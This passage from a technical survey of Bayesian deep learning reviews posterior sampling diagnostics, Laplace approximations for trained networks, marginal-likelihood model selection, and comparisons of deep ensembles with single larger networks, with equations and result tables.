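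The same mechanism can hurt when data are scarce, which is when overfitting is worst. With fewer training examples, more combinations of inputs are constant among them by chance, and Izmailov and colleagues found that the Bayesian average can do worse than a MAP estimate on very small training sets. Wenzel and colleagues had mixed results when they shrank their training sets. On CIFAR-10, the average at $T=1$ got worse only gradually, while the NLL of ordinary training rose steeply. On the film reviews, the Bayesian average got worse quickly.

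### Did the chains cover the posterior?

Conclusions from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo depend on the chains having visited each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. The usual check, $\hat R$, compares the variance of a quantity across all chains pooled to its variance within single chains. A value near 1 means the chains agree. For the predicted probabilities, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. For the weights, most values were small but some were very large, so the chains were sampling from different regions.

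The posterior is a distribution over weights, so a wide region of good solutions should count for more than a narrow one. Chains could agree in their predictions and still spend too much time in narrow regions. If those regions generalise worse, the measured average would be worse than the true posterior average.

Large values for the weights do not prove that coverage was incomplete, however, because two chains can sit in copies of the same region that differ only in the order of the hidden units and so give the same predictions. Disagreement in the predictions is better evidence, and one chain still chose a different label from the other two on 6% of CIFAR-10 test images. Izmailov and colleagues concede that no diagnostic can rule out an undiscovered region that holds most of the probability.

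The doubt weakens any claim about exactly how much the true average gains over an ensemble. It does not affect the result on pixels that were always zero, because that result follows from Bayes' rule and holds for a perfect sampler. The result is also consistent with the optimality of Bayesian prediction, which assumes test data of the same kind as the training data.

### Sampling in 2025 and 2026

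Sampling has become more attractive as a practical method. *Position* (2026), which argues for a return to sampling in Bayesian deep learning, attributes its earlier neglect to samplers that got stuck in regions of low probability and needed the full data set at every step. It also argues that a modest set of good samples can describe the posterior more faithfully than a fitted distribution of fixed shape. Gillis and Trappenberg agree that sampling is more faithful than variational inference, but warn that it takes a lot of computation and depends heavily on its settings.

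Sequential Monte Carlo moves many weight settings through the posterior in parallel, which spreads the sampling over many processors. Using the full dataset can take too much computation for large networks, so *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) studies versions that use small batches of data for image classification.

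## Laplace approximations for trained networks, 2018 to 2025

Sampling the posterior takes far more computation than ordinary training. The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and places a Gaussian around its weights, with a width set by the curvature of the loss. MacKay did this in 1992 for networks small enough that he could store the whole Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Between 2018 and 2021 several groups extended the method to networks with millions of weights. They changed how it approximates the curvature, how it turns the Gaussian into a prediction, and which weights it treats as uncertain.

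### Approximating the curvature

Take one training example. Let $f$ be the network's outputs, $J$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, $r$ the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the outputs, and $\Lambda$ minus its second derivative. By the chain rule,

$$-\nabla^2 \log p(y \mid x, w) = J^{\top}\Lambda J - \sum_c r_c\,\nabla^2 f_c .$$

The last term of the Hessian contains second derivatives of the whole network, which take too much computation. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix drops this term and keeps $J^{\top}\Lambda J$, summed over the examples. It needs only first derivatives of the network and never has negative curvature. The exact Hessian can have negative curvature if training stopped short of a minimum, and the matching Gaussian would then need a negative variance.

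The Gauss-Newton matrix still has one row and one column per weight. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*, made it small enough to store with a Kronecker factorisation, which others had developed to speed up training. Consider a layer with inputs $a_i$, and let $g_j$ be the gradient at its output $j$. The gradient for the weight between them is $a_i g_j$, so the curvature that links this weight to the one between input $k$ and output $l$ is the average of $a_i a_k g_j g_l$. If the inputs and the gradients are treated as independent, the average splits in two:

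$$\mathbb{E}[a_i a_k\, g_j g_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[a_i a_k]\;\mathbb{E}[g_j g_l].$$

The Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation represents each layer's block of the curvature matrix as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block has $10^{12}$ entries, but the two factors have a million each. Inverting the block only requires inverting the factors. The drawback is that the approximation treats weights in different layers as independent.

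Ritter and colleagues (2018) applied a Laplace approximation with a Kronecker-factored curvature matrix to networks that were already trained. They reported better uncertainty estimates than dropout or a diagonal Laplace approximation, which ignores all correlations between weights. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) compared three versions of the matrix on a small classifier of clothing images. The negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.302 for the diagonal version, 0.282 for the Kronecker version and 0.285 for the full matrix. Predictions took 31 seconds with the Kronecker version, about as long as with the diagonal one, and 63 seconds with the full matrix.

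### Predicting with the linearised network

The obvious way to predict is to draw weights from the Gaussian, run the network with each draw, and average. With the Gauss-Newton matrix this can fail badly, and Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, explained why. The term that the Gauss-Newton matrix drops is exactly zero in two cases. One is a network that predicts every training example perfectly, which would be a sign of overfitting. The other is a network that is linear in its weights. Using the matrix therefore amounts to replacing the network with

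$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, w) = f(x, w_{\text{MAP}}) + J(x)\,(w - w_{\text{MAP}}),$$

and the Gaussian is an approximate posterior for this linear model. Predictions should come from the same model.

Their smallest example uses a network with two weights, $f(x) = 5\tanh(wx+b)$, and labels that switch from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. Only positive slopes $w$ fit the data, but the Gaussian approximation is symmetric and wide enough to include negative ones. When a sampled slope is negative, the original network's probabilities fall where they should rise. The linearised model extrapolates linearly in the weights from their trained values, so the same sample does little harm.

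On CIFAR-10, with a convolutional network, the difference was dramatic:

| Prediction from | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights alone | 80.9% | 0.605 | 0.066 |
| Original network, sampled weights | 21.7% | 2.114 | 0.095 |
| Original network, Ritter and colleagues' narrower Gaussian | 80.8% | 0.588 | 0.052 |
| Linearised network, sampled weights | 81.4% | 0.601 | 0.084 |
| Gaussian process form of the linearised network | 81.0% | 0.555 | 0.017 |

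Linearising fixed the failure but barely improved on the trained weights and was slightly worse calibrated. Rewriting the linearised network as a Gaussian process, computed here from 3,200 of the training images, gave a clearer gain. Immer and colleagues attribute the Gaussian process's better calibration to its use of the full covariance.

### A confidence that depends on the input

In the linearised network each output has a Gaussian distribution, whose mean $m$ is the trained network's score and whose variance is $v = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights. With two labels, the prediction is the average of $\mathrm{sigmoid}(s)$ over scores $s$ drawn from this Gaussian. That average has no exact formula, but the sigmoid curve is very close to the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian, for which the average does have one. This probit approximation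 gives

$$p(y=1 \mid x) \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

Suppose the score is $m = 4$. With $v = 0$ the confidence is 0.98, the same as the ordinary network's, and with $v = 1$ it is 0.97. With $v = 20$ the denominator is 2.98, so the score shrinks to 1.34 and the confidence falls to 0.79. The formula requires no sampling, and it never changes the predicted label because it keeps the sign of the score. It works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input, and the temperature is higher where the training data leave the score more uncertain.

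### Treating only the last layer as uncertain

A network's last layer is linear in its weights. If only those weights are uncertain, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Hessian and the linearised prediction is exact, so two of the approximations are no longer needed. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that treating only the last layer as uncertain is enough to correct one kind of overconfidence.

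Earlier work had shown that a ReLU classifier becomes almost certain about nearly any input if one multiplies the input by a large enough number. Far from the data such a network is linear along any straight line from the origin, so its score grows without limit. In a last-layer Laplace approximation the standard deviation of the score grows at the same rate. If the score is $4\delta$ and its variance $20\delta^2$, the confidence is 0.79 at $\delta = 1$ and levels off at 0.81 however large $\delta$ becomes, while the ordinary network's confidence goes to 1. In general, the limit for two labels is at most

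$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the vector of trained last-layer weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ the Gaussian's variance in its narrowest direction.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested last-layer Laplace on networks that separate two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes. On random noise scaled up 100 times, average confidence was 98.9% for the ordinary network, 97.6% after temperature scaling and 50.6% with last-layer Laplace. Last-layer Laplace also lowered average confidence on ordinary test photographs, from 96.3% to 76.4%. They had chosen the prior variance partly to lower the network's confidence on noise images, which accounts for some of both drops.

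Gains were smaller on more realistic inputs. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was less confident about a photograph of a house number than about a CIFAR-10 image 95.8% of the time, compared with 96.1% with temperature scaling and 96.4% with last-layer Laplace, where guessing would give 50%. Last-layer Laplace took 1.7 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set, against 1.2 for the ordinary network and 151 for a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation over all layers. Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey still describes last-layer versions as the most practical.

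### The 2021 comparison

Daxberger and colleagues wanted to show that the Laplace approximation was neglected because of misconceptions about how much computation it needs and how well it works. They released a software library and compared many variants, then chose last-layer Laplace with Kronecker factors and the probit formula as the library's default. Applied after training, this default usually did better than a Gaussian over all the weights, which tended to underfit. They then tested it on the same kind of wide residual network against five alternatives. The last two columns of the table show the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on images from data sets it had not seen, and how often it was less confident on such an image than on a CIFAR-10 image.

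| Method | Memory (MB) | Confidence, unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar image ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11 | 76.1% | 92.1% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 12 | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 22 | 58.8% | 88.7% |
| Ensemble of five | 55 | 65.4% | 94.0% |
| Cyclical sampling | 132 | 69.4% | 90.6% |
| SWAG | 440 | 68.1% | 91.3% |

Laplace added almost nothing to the time for training or prediction. Ensembles, variational inference and cyclical sampling took two to five times as long as a single network, and SWAG took more than ten times as long to predict. On ordinary test images, Laplace had the lowest calibration error and kept the single network's accuracy, while variational inference and cyclical sampling were less accurate. On distorted images, every method improved clearly on the single network. A Laplace variant with a different curvature matrix did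 best on the distorted images, but its calibration on ordinary images was slightly worse.

In Daxberger and colleagues' image tests, the ensemble was still better at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, and Laplace hardly improved on the single network. These tests left out temperature scaling, which Ashukha and colleagues had included when they found a Laplace approximation little better than a single network. Daxberger and colleagues included it in a further test on five data sets with realistic shifts, such as tissue slides from other hospitals and reviews by other customers. There Laplace was much better calibrated than the unmodified networks and about as good as temperature scaling and ensembles.

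Researchers have continued to use Laplace approximations, including on the LoRA weights of language models. *laplax* (2025) is a newer library for applying them to networks written in JAX, Google's numerical software.

### The part of overfitting that remains

A Laplace approximation added after training reduces the overconfidence that overfitting causes, but does not correct the network's wrong answers. If a network has memorised a mislabelled photograph and therefore gives similar photographs the wrong label, the label stays wrong because the approximation's Gaussian is centred on the trained weights. At best the wrong label's probability drops, for example from 0.98 to 0.79, which removes much of the loss on confident mistakes. The Gaussian also covers only one mode of the posterior, unlike a deep ensemble.

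Overfitting also makes the Gaussian less informative. With two labels, $\Lambda$ for a training example is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right label. This is 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. If a network is almost certain about all its training examples, the data therefore add very little curvature, and the widths of the Gaussian depend mostly on the prior.

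This makes the prior variance the setting that matters most. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence falls steadily as the variance grows, and returns to the ordinary network's as the variance goes to zero. A large variance also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, so practitioners usually choose the variance on held-out data, much as they would choose a temperature.

### Marginal likelihood without validation data

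MacKay had set hyperparameters such as the prior precision from the training data alone, by maximising the marginal likelihood. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) revived this method for large networks, using MacKay's Laplace formula with an approximate Hessian instead of the exact one. The determinant in this formula is the hard part to compute, but with Kronecker factors, the determinant for a layer with prior precision $\alpha$ is the product of $q_i u_j + \alpha$ over all pairs of the factors' eigenvalues $q_i$ and $u_j$.

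MacKay's loop retrained the network after every change of weight decay. Immer and colleagues adjust it during a single run:

1. Train normally for a number of epochs.
2. Compute the estimate at the current weights.
3. Take several gradient steps that raise it by changing the weight decay of each layer, the assumed noise or the temperature of the outputs.
4. Continue training with the new values, and repeat steps 2 and 3 every few epochs.
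5. After training, compare different network designs by their final estimates.

Used this way, the Laplace approximation can reduce wrong answers as well as overconfidence, because changing the weight decay changes the trained weights. Immer and colleagues report that on standard regression and image data sets, their method matched or beat cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. They also compared about 40 networks of different sizes and designs on each data set, and those with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on test data. The derivation assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is not true in the middle of training, but a correction for this gave worse results.

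### The objection, and a conditional version

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argued that the marginal likelihood answers a different question. It is the probability that the prior would have produced the training data, whereas a practitioner wants to know how well the model will predict after it has learned from those data. The gap is visible when the marginal likelihood is written as a product of predictions, each made from the examples before it:

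$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid\mathcal{M}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\mathcal{D}_i \mid \mathcal{D}_{<i}, \mathcal{M}).$$

The first factors come from a model fitted to almost no data. A broad prior makes these factors low, even if the model then learns quickly and ends up with the better predictions.

The model with the higher marginal likelihood can make worse predictions. Suppose that a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. The marginal likelihood of this sequence is about 10% higher under a model that fixes the coin as fair than under a model with a uniform prior on the bias. After the 100 tosses, the uniform-prior model predicts heads with probability 0.598. If the true bias is 0.6, its expected NLL on the next toss is 0.673, against 0.693 for the fair-coin model.

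The conditional marginal likelihood that Lotfi and colleagues propose leaves out the early factors:

$$p(\mathcal{D}_{\ge m}\mid\mathcal{D}_{<m},\mathcal{M}) = \prod_{i=m}^{n} p(\mathcal{D}_i \mid \mathcal{D}_{<i}, \mathcal{M}).$$

If the first ten tosses contained six heads and the comparison covers only the other 90, the model with the free bias is favored by about two to one. The result depends on which examples come first and how many are left out. The conditional version is close to ordinary validation, since it scores predictions for data the model has not seen. Unlike cross-validation, it can tune thousands of settings at once.

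Lotfi and colleagues found that the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with test performance across network designs, and that maximising it can cause either underfitting or overfitting. They conclude that the Laplace estimate is poorly suited to choosing designs and settings for modern networks. This contradicts Immer and colleagues' conclusion, although the upward trend Immer and colleagues found across 40 networks could hold even if the estimate picked the wrong network in some pairs. The estimate also tended to favour the smaller of two equally accurate networks, which is consistent with a Bayesian razor but is little help in predicting which will generalise better. For overfitting, it is safer to regard the marginal likelihood as useful when no data can be spared for validation, and a held-out set as the better judge when there is one.

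### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

MultiSWAG fits a Gaussian around the weights of each ensemble member. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still helps as the ensemble grows, using two photograph datasets, one of film-review sentences and one of molecules. They trained each network 30 times from different random starts and fitted Gaussians to each copy with last-layer Laplace and SWAG. A third method reshaped the Laplace Gaussian with a series of learned transformations. For each ensemble size, they drew 30 random combinations of networks and averaged 200 weight samples per prediction. The table gives their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100.

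| Members | NLL, plain | NLL, SWAG | NLL, Laplace | ECE, plain | ECE, SWAG | ECE, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.997 | 0.066 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.863 | 0.884 | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.034 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.044 | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 0.049 | 0.079 | 0.082 |

The Gaussians helped with one or two networks, had no effect or did slight harm with five, and hurt with ten or more. Accuracy rose from about 74% to 79% and was nearly the same for all three methods. Across all the data sets, plain networks had the worst average rank on NLL as single networks and the best in ensembles of 10 and 20. The exception was the molecule data, where some Bayesian ensembles kept a small lead.

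Jordahn and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Drawing more than 200 samples brought no further gain, and weights fitted on validation data were almost equal for all members. Shrinking every Gaussian towards its centre nearly always improved the larger ensembles, so the added spread was hurting their performance.

The members of the Laplace ensemble may have been tuned one at a time, and well-calibrated members can make an underconfident ensemble. The highest averaged probability can never exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities, so averaging cannot raise the mean confidence, but it does raise accuracy. Twenty perfectly calibrated networks with 73.5% accuracy would have a mean confidence of 73.5%. If their ensemble is right 79.2% of the time, it is underconfident by at least 5.7 points. The Laplace networks had these accuracies and were close to calibrated, and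 their ensemble's calibration error was 8.2%. Plain networks start out overconfident, which offsets part of this underconfidence.

Bayesian ensembles remained slightly better than plain ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but large Bayesian ensembles made worse predictions on familiar ones. Jordahn and colleagues recommend last-layer Laplace to practitioners with memory for only a few networks, and plain ensembles to those who can store more.

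## Several small networks or one large one, 2020 to 2026

Studies of deep ensembles usually compare the ensemble with one of its own members. But an ensemble of five networks takes as much storage and arithmetic as a single network five times as large, and larger networks usually predict better too. The 2019 benchmark on shifted data included a network of double width, and from 2020 several groups compared ensembles with single larger networks using equal computing resources.

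### Splitting a fixed budget

Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, held the total number of parameters constant and varied the number of networks that shared it. The number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of its width, so sixteen networks of a quarter of the width have about as many parameters as one of full width. On CIFAR-100, a standard wide residual network with 36.8 million parameters classified 80.60% of the test images correctly, while sixteen thinner networks with the same total classified 82.52% correctly. Splitting the parameters also gave better results on CIFAR-10, with another type of image classifier, and with Transformers that translated German into English. The single network did as well or better only at the smallest budgets.

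Accuracy rises steeply as a small network widens, then levels off. It also levels off as an ensemble grows, but starts higher when the members are good. With a small budget, one network does best because it is still improving quickly as it widens. With a large budget, a single network has almost stopped improving, and a few medium-sized networks do better than either one wide network or many thin ones. Chirkova and colleagues chose the weight decay and dropout rate separately for each network size, so settings suited to smaller networks do not explain the wide networks' lower accuracy. Splitting the budget across several networks also gave better accuracy when they turned off all regularisation.

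The same group measured the rates of improvement. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, start from the probability that a member gives to the right answer on some input, which varies between members with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Expanding the logarithm around $\mu$ gives the expected NLL of $n$ members:

$$\mathrm{NLL}_n \approx -\log\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2n\mu^2}.$$

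With $\mu = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, an infinite ensemble has an NLL of 0.511. The NLL is about 0.056 higher for one network and 0.011 higher for five, so five members achieve four fifths of the possible gain.

In experiments with each model at its best temperature, the excess over the limit did fall almost as fast as $1/n$. For a single network, it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of parameters, so a network four times as large had about half the excess. The best split usually contained far more than one network, and six trained networks were enough to predict it closely. The largest wide residual networks gained less from ensembling. Lobacheva and colleagues suspected that these networks needed more regularisation, but could not rule out that wider networks are less diverse.

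*When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared networks by arithmetic operations per prediction instead of parameters. On CIFAR-10, eight narrow networks matched the 95% accuracy of one network four times as wide, using 80 million operations instead of 150 million. On ImageNet, the paper tested EfficientNets, a family of classifiers from B0 (the smallest) to B7 whose designers had already tuned the balance of depth, width and image resolution. Two copies of B3 were more accurate than one B4 and used fewer operations, but ensembles of B0 were much less accurate than B1. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) reports the same pattern: ensembles did better than the largest EfficientNets, while single networks did better at small computing budgets. It gives the usual explanation that the error of small networks is mostly bias,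 which averaging does not reduce, while the error of large ones is mostly variance.

Kondratyuk and colleagues trained without special data augmentation to see the effects of overfitting, and this probably helped the ensembles. They also searched automatically for ensembles whose members had different designs, but using the best single design for every member worked better.

### Sharing weights between members

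Two methods from 2020 make the members of an ensemble share most of their weights. In *BatchEnsemble*, all members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member multiplies that matrix elementwise by the outer product of two vectors of its own. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each extra member adds 2,000 numbers to the million shared weights.

*Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020) fits several ensemble members into one ordinary network. The network takes, say, three images at once and returns three predictions, one for each image. During training the images are unrelated, so the network learns to process them separately. To classify a new image, it receives three copies and averages its three predictions. The subnetworks settled in different regions of low loss and often disagreed, while a network with one input and three output layers gave three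 nearly identical predictions.

### An ensemble and a larger network of equal accuracy

Even if a larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy, the ensemble might still give better uncertainty estimates or perform better under distribution shift. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). They gathered 137 CIFAR-10 classifiers of 32 designs and 78 ImageNet classifiers that others had trained. To form ensembles, they trained five copies each of ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The shifted test sets contained new images collected by the original procedure, images of the same classes from another source, or artificially distorted images.

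They measure the uncertainty of a prediction $f$ by

$$U(f) = 1 - \sum_c f_c^2,$$

where $f_c$ is the probability of label $c$. This is the chance that two labels drawn from the prediction would differ. The uncertainty of an ensemble's average prediction $\bar f$ splits exactly into two parts:

$$U(\bar f) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(f_m)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert f_m-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance between members}}.$$

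Suppose two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble predicts (0.7, 0.3), with an uncertainty of 0.42. The difference of 0.08 is the variance between the members' predictions, summed over the two labels at 0.04 each.

The same variance is the ensemble's gain in Brier score, by Krogh and Vedelsby's identity applied to each label's probability:

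$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert f_m-e_y\rVert^2 - \lVert \bar f-e_y\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert f_m-\bar f\rVert^2 ,$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 for the right label and 0 elsewhere. If the first label is right, the two members score 0.02 and 0.50, an average of 0.26, and the ensemble scores 0.18. The gain is again 0.08. If the second label is right, the scores are much worse (1.06 on average and 0.98 for the ensemble) but the gain is the same.

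Abe and colleagues found more variance among ensemble members on shifted data, but it came with extra uncertainty in the individual networks, which can be measured with a single network. Many researchers had read the variance as a separate warning signal. They expected it to rise on unfamiliar data even where each member remained confident, because the members lack common training examples there to keep them in agreement. But among inputs on which the members were equally uncertain on average, Abe and colleagues found nearly the same variance on familiar and shifted data, with differences of a few percentage points at most or too small to be statistically significant.

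This is a problem for the common practice of treating the variance as epistemic uncertainty and the members' average uncertainty as aleatoric. Abe and colleagues also showed that exact Bayesian inference does give more variance on shifted data at a fixed noise level, so they advise against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples. Their shifted images all belonged to classes the networks had trained on, so the result may not hold for completely unfamiliar inputs, such as the house numbers on which Fort and colleagues' networks disagreed most.

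Abe and colleagues next compared an ensemble of four small residual networks (ResNet-18) with one network of the same depth and four times the width (WideResNet-18-4). Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test set and about 0.210 on newly collected images of the same classes. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images. Their per-image improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the test set and 0.76 on the new images, about as high as between two ensembles or two single networks of matching performance.

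The comparison matched performance but not size. A network four times as wide has about 16 times the parameters, so the single network was roughly four times as large as the whole ensemble. The experiment is good evidence that ensembles and larger networks improve predictions in the same way, but it provides little evidence about which makes better use of a fixed number of parameters.

Abe and colleagues tested robustness using an earlier finding that a network's accuracy on a shifted test set is close to a linear function of its accuracy on the ordinary one. An ensemble that was more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicts would lie above that line. The ensembles lay on it, and the coefficients of the lines fitted to ensembles and to single networks differed by at most 1%. The result was the same for NLL, the Brier score and a squared version of the calibration error, and for ensembles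 of different designs, MC dropout and the two weight-sharing methods. Ensembles beat single networks on shifted data because they are also better on ordinary data, and a larger network with the same ordinary score does equally well on shifted data.

Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, and call it "a tool of convenience", because training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

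### What the theory of random features predicts

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this equivalence for a simplified network. A random-feature model is a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values, so that only the output weights $\theta_i$ learn:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i, x).$$

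Here $\phi(\omega_i,x)$ is the output of hidden unit $i$, called a feature, and $\omega_i$ holds its random weights. With more features than training examples, many settings of $\theta$ fit the data exactly, and gradient descent started at $\theta = 0$ finds the one with the smallest norm. Dern and colleagues proved that the average of infinitely many such models, each with its own random features, makes the same prediction at every input as one model with infinitely many features.

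The theorem assumes that all models train on the same data, that the features do not take extreme values too often, and that the features are varied enough to fit any set of labels. ReLU features break the last condition, but smooth functions arbitrarily close to them satisfy it. Without weight decay, the two predictions match exactly. With a small weight-decay penalty $\lambda$, they differ by at most a constant times $\lambda$.

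The effect of averaging on overfitting depends on whether the models are overparameterised. When models have fewer features than examples, none of them can fit every label, and averaging reduces overfitting by acting like an additional weight penalty. When they have more features than examples, each one fits every training point, including the mislabelled ones, so their average does too.

For a finite budget, Dern and colleagues compared $M$ models of $D$ features each with one model of $MD$ features. Both have the same average prediction, so only their variances can differ. Averaging $M$ models divides the variance by $M$, and giving one model $M$ times as many features does approximately the same, because the variance falls in proportion to $1/D$. The two options therefore perform about equally. In their experiment on California house prices, with 12,000 examples, ensembles of ordinary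 trained networks also performed about as well as single networks with the same number of parameters.

The theorem also gives the variance between members a meaning. Since the average model is the infinitely wide one, the variance is the expected squared change in a model's prediction if it became infinitely wide. This agrees with Abe and colleagues' image-by-image correlations. In the special case of Gaussian features and $N$ training examples, the variance is

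$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = r(x)^2\,\frac{\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D-N-1},$$

where $r(x)^2$ is the posterior variance of the matching Gaussian process and $\lVert h_\infty\rVert$ measures the complexity of the infinitely wide model. The ensemble's disagreement is then proportional to a true Bayesian uncertainty at every input. But it shrinks as the models widen. With six examples, going from 200 to 2,000 features cuts it tenfold, while the Gaussian process, which is Neal's infinitely wide Bayesian network, stays as uncertain as before. With realistic features even the proportionality fails, and the two kinds of uncertainty can peak at different inputs.

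Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) proved in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* that when a fixed number of features is divided equally among $K$ models, and each arrangement uses its best weight penalty, the expected error rises with $K$, so one large model does best. This happens because, when the penalty is adjusted to keep the bias constant, enlarging one model reduces the variance faster than adding models does. The proof treats the features as Gaussian and uses an error formula that becomes accurate for large models and data sets.

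Splitting one large model into several small ones often reduces accuracy only slightly. In simulations with 1,024 features and CIFAR-10 images sorted into two groups, the error rose noticeably only once each model had fewer features than there were training examples. Ensembles also performed nearly as well as possible over a wider range of penalties, which helps when the penalty can't be tuned precisely. Ruben and colleagues conclude that a random-feature ensemble can beat a single model of the same total size only when the penalty is wrong and the single model overfits. This agrees with Sollich and Krogh's 1995 calculation, in which averaging only made up for too little weight decay. In language models trained on limited text, however, ensembles clearly outperform larger single networks.

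The theory seems to contradict the experiments of 2020, where sixteen thin networks beat a wide one after tuning. Coarse tuning may explain part of the gap, since a grid search finds the best settings only approximately. A more important reason may be how parameters are counted. Doubling a random-feature model's width doubles its trained parameters, but doubling a deep network's width multiplies them by about four. If a deep network's variance is also inversely proportional to its width, a network of a quarter of the width has four times the variance. Averaging sixteen of them then leaves a quarter of the wide network's variance, with the same number of parameters. This fits the rates that Lobacheva and colleagues measured, a square root for network size and nearly $1/n$ for ensemble size. The calculation leaves out the higher bias of thin networks, which is why splitting too far hurts. Deep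 networks also learn their features, and Ruben and colleagues expect any true exception to their theorem to come from feature learning.

### Disagreement relative to error

A practitioner who has trained one large network needs to know whether training more is worth the trouble. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, answer this with the ratio of two rates. The first is how often two networks predict different labels, and the second is how often a single network is wrong. Let $\mathrm{DER}$ be the disagreement rate divided by the error rate, and let $\mathrm{EIR}$ be the fraction of the average error that a majority vote removes. With $K$ labels, they prove that

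$$\mathrm{DER} \;\ge\; \mathrm{EIR} \;\ge\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\mathrm{DER} - \frac{3K-4}{K}.$$

If the networks are wrong on 5% of inputs and disagree on 2%, the ratio of disagreement to error is 0.4, and voting can remove at most 40% of the errors. At a ratio of 1.5, voting is guaranteed to remove at least half of the errors when there are two labels, and at least a tenth when there are ten. The theorem assumes what Theisen and colleagues call competence, which roughly means that narrow majorities are right at least as often as they are wrong. Without competence, a vote can have twice the error of the average member, but the assumption held in all their experiments.

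The ratio depended strongly on whether the members fit their training data exactly. Theisen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 with many widths and batch sizes. Every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of networks with zero training error, and these ensembles gained much less from voting. For random-feature classifiers, the ratio and the gain peaked at the smallest size at which a model can fit its training set exactly, and fell at larger sizes. In random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, the ratio stays high however large the trees are allowed to become, because a tree stops growing once it has fitted its data.

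The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples that Izmailov and colleagues published do not fit their training data exactly, and they had ratios above 1 and gained a lot from voting. This helps explain why the Bayesian average improved so much on its individual samples. All these results are about voting errors, and averaging can still lower the NLL of networks that nearly always agree on the label.

### Wider networks that agree more

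Dern and colleagues' formula predicts that disagreement shrinks as networks widen, and Kirsch (2025) found this in trained networks in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten MNIST classifiers, each with two hidden layers, at widths from 1 to 128 times a base size. The measure of disagreement was the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities. The last column gives the probability that an ensemble's members disagreed more about a picture of clothing than about a digit.

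| Width | Accuracy | Disagreement, digits | Disagreement, clothing | Clothing ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 97.97% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 82.4% |
| 4× | 98.59% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 84.0% |
| 32× | 98.66% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 84.7% |
| 128× | 98.50% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 84.8% |

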